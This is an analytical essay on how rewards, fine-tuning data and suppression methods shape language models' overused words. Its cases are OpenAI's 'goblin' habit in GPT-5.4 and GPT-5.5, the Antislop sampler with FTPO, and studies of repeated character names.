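The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore

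(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the personality as without it. Not all of this difference can come from a reward. The instructions themselves invite whimsical comparisons, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask it about different things.

To look for a reward that favoured creature words, OpenAI used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't measure how large the bonus was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of answer in each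 dataset, creature words would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance.

The comparison itself is a bigger concern than chance, because nobody tested the effect of changing only the word "goblin" in an answer. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. The word may have spread because it tended to appear in answers that scored well for other reasons, not because the reward favored the word itself. Scoring the same answers again with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would distinguish between these explanations.

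The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. To use invented figures, if the rate with the instructions rose fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 200, the rate without them might rise from 1 in 78,000 to about 1 in 16,000. If style transfers this easily, raters could have influenced how a model writes scientific abstracts even if they never read any.

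### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that strengthened the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words, and those words became more common in the model's answers. Some of these answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which made the model even more likely to use the words. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". It also found "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate.

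GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the words by imitation, although according to OpenAI a reward had put them in the examples. The post does not report how common the words were in the data or what happened when the company retrained a model without those examples. The loop is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI has not published a test of it.

GPT-5.5 kept the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The SFT examples or a reward still in use during training could have caused this increase.

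The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes users who noticed that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. Their reports are evidence from outside OpenAI that the habit existed, but the only account of its cause is OpenAI's, and the company released no data that others could check.

OpenAI's post does not identify the source of the reward, although Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes it to rankings by human evaluators. The reward could have come from a reward model trained on human choices, or from a language model judging how well each answer fitted a written description of the personality. A language model judge could have favored answers with goblins even if no person ever had. The case therefore supports the general claim that a reward can promote particular words, but it does not show whether the preference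 for those words began with raters or with the reward model.

### Removing the reward and filtering the data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking became less common. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because it would have happened even without any change to the model. Nerdy answers contained about 66% of the mentions, so mentions would fall by about that much as soon as Nerdy's users switched to other personalities.

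OpenAI says it has removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. A brief search found no later statement on whether this worked in subsequent models. Even if it did, that would not separate the two accounts, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together. A proper test would be to train a model from the start without the reward but with the old SFT examples, which would show how much of the habit could persist through imitation.

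Filtering is also practical only for rare words. A developer can drop examples that mention goblins and lose almost no data. But if "crucial" appears in a fifth of answers, about 36% of answer pairs contain it, and filtering out a hundred stock words would remove most of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with formatting when they deleted every pair that contained bold type or a list, which removed 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%, and it also did worse on safety and reasoning.

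Such losses make it harder to identify causes. If a language model trained on the filtered data used fewer lists, the cause might be the lists missing from the data or the loss of half the comparisons, which would make the reward less accurate in general.

Changing the reward avoids this confusion because it can leave the data intact. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for jargon and vagueness by retraining the reward model on counterfactual pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give each answer two scores, whose sum had to predict which answer had won. An extra training term pushed the first score to be unrelated to the amount of formatting and the second to follow it closely. They then kept only the first score. The bold version scored higher in 50.5% of test pairs, down from 89%, and the list version in 53%, down from 92.5%, while accuracy stayed about the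 same or improved.

The same method could work for words, by counting stock words instead of bold phrases and without discarding any answers. But the repair would remove any reward that correlates with the words, even where the correlation exists because thorough answers happen to contain them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the repaired reward model to rank existing assistants, not to train a language model, so their experiments show how adding a preference changes a model's answers but not how removing it does.

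### Telling the model to stop

For GPT-5.5, which had already finished training, OpenAI relied on an instruction in the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to what the user asked.

A model can follow an instruction to avoid a word equally well whether the word came from raters, a reward model or SFT examples, so the instruction's success reveals little about the habit's origin. The need for the instruction is more informative. OpenAI had to add it to Codex, which did not have the Nerdy personality, so the habit must by then have been part of the model and not just a response to that personality's instructions. OpenAI also published a command that removes the lines about goblins from the Codex prompt, so anyone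 with access could have run the same tasks with and without those lines and compared how often the words appeared.

Instructions to avoid stock words work better when they name the words. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which found that banning "Tiber" and other common names led models to use "Hemlock", also tested a general request to avoid clichéd names. Repetition got slightly worse in 13 of 20 models, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Banning 20 specific names reduced repetition substantially. In a smaller test on the opening words of sentences, the general request raised the share of one stock opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

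A likely reason is that the model does not treat the words it overuses as clichés. Asking an assistant to "write naturally" may therefore produce just as many stock words as before, whereas asking it not to use "delve" or "crucial" at least names specific words to avoid.

### Suppressing words from a list

A more forceful method blocks the words as the model writes. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, first identified candidates by having Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts. For each word or phrase they computed

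overuse ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

"Elara" had a ratio of 85,513, "unsettlingly" 3,833 and "stammered" 2,043. Among three-word sequences with function words removed, "heart hammered ribs" had a ratio of 1,192 and "felt profound sense" 550.

The ratios for single words are probably too high because Paech and colleagues compared the model's fiction with word frequencies from general English, and characters in stories stammer much more often than people in news articles or on Wikipedia. The ratios for phrases are more trustworthy because most of the human text behind them was also fiction. A ratio as large as the one for "Elara" also depends heavily on a tiny human frequency, so it is better read as a sign that the name is almost unknown in human writing than as a measurement.

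Their *Antislop sampler* lets the model write normally until a listed phrase is complete. It then returns to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability p, and has the model choose again:

new p = old p × 10^(−10s)

The setting s runs from 0, which permits the phrase, to 1, which in effect forbids it. Suppose a user wants an essay about tapestry weaving and the model has just written "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". The sampler discards candidates with less than a tenth of the leading candidate's probability, so it rejects "Mural" and the essay stays on tapestry. When there are good alternatives, the sampler chooses another word.

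Waiting for the whole phrase to appear before backtracking avoids a problem with banning tokens. If the model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the first token also rules out every other word that begins with the token "cat". However, constant backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the suppression into the model. Each time the sampler backtracked, it produced a training example containing the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable replacements. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might begin "Elara" and the replacements might be "Nadia" and "Freya". Their method, *final token preference optimization* (FTPO), raises the replacements' scores relative to the rejected token's until they lead by a set margin, and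 penalises changes to the scores of other tokens. They compared it with DPO on the same preference pairs.

| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality, out of 100 | Variety of words, original = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
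| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The sampler removed all the listed patterns without lowering the quality score. FTPO kept quality and variety close to the original, while DPO damaged both. But GPT-5 gave the quality scores, and no human readers took part. A language model may be good at detecting broken sentences, the main problem with the DPO versions, but fail to penalize phrases that irritate people, such as "a profound sense". The paper calls for a replication with human raters.

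The paper's most interesting evidence about cause comes from its DPO runs. Every preference pair rejected a token that began a stock phrase, and the phrases became about 80% less common. Preference data alone can therefore change vocabulary a great deal, at least when it is used to make phrases less common. However, these pairs were much more precise than anything raters supply, because each one isolated the exact place where a phrase began. The same training would also reduce a habit the model had learned from SFT examples, so the result doesn't show where the habit came from.

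Reversing the pairs would be more informative. Researchers could take a model that rarely uses a word, train it on pairs of whole answers in which the version with the word is preferred slightly more often than not, and measure how common the word becomes. This would directly test whether a preference near 52.4% is enough to increase the word's use.

### When one favourite replaces another

Suppression might also just move the repetition to a new word. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measured this with the probability that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, have the same name. For a name that appears c times among N characters, its contribution is

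c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

and the total is the sum over all names. The researchers separated names that had already been common in a model's normal output from new ones. Because of rounding, the first row below does not add up exactly.

| Average of 19 models | From names already common | From new names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| List of 20 forbidden names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

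With the ban, the share of characters with a model's most common name fell from 20.9% to 7.9%. New names became more repetitive, but they replaced less than a fifth of the repetition that the ban removed. The study calls this a balloon effect and argues that lists displace repetition without removing it, which is a stronger claim than its figures support.

Another drawback was that the models turned to invented names. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in the register of real American names fell from 52.2% to 20.2%, and in German stories, checked against a Berlin register, it fell from 42.7% to 8.7%.

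The emergence of "Hemlock" as the new favourite once "Tiber" was gone suggests that training had narrowed the choice of names in general, or had favoured several names, "Tiber" most strongly. If training had given a bonus only to "Tiber", the remaining names would have appeared in the same proportions to one another as before training, and no new favourite would have emerged.

A prompt that lists names to avoid is an imperfect test of this, because the list itself can affect which names a model generates. Llama 3.3 70B, which the averages above leave out, rarely named its characters until it received such a list. It then used "Zorvath" for 78 characters and "Zephyrine" for 73 in about 200 stories, apparently in response to the ban.

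A version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO avoids that difficulty because its prompt contained no list. Two of its characters had a 4.4% chance of sharing a name, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary model. "Elara" dropped out of its three most common names, but "Tiber" stayed in first place. When the researchers also banned that model's 20 most common names, "Fitzwilliam" became the most common, given to 51 characters.

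Another approach worked better than either. The researchers had each model write its story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program picked one set at random, using those probabilities. This cut repetition by 89% without forbidding any names. Rejecting sets containing overused names increased the reduction to 95%. The models could evidently produce many other names when asked for alternatives, so the repetition fits a general narrowing of their choices better than an inability to produce anything but "Elara".

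The goblin case is similar. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so the reward seems to have favoured a kind of metaphor rather than one word. This may be why the Codex instruction also rules out other animals and creatures, since a model forbidden only to mention goblins could have used trolls instead.

It is not known whether ordinary stock words behave like this. The character-name study predicts that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common but leaves the test to future work. The Antislop sampler would suit this test because it blocks a word without mentioning it to the model. Researchers could block "crucial" in a few thousand answers and see what replaces it. If the replacement is mostly "important", as it would be in human writing, training probably favoured "crucial" specifically. If "pivotal" and "vital" replace it much more often than they would in human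 writing, training probably favoured a broader style, and removing words one at a time would leave most of that style in place.
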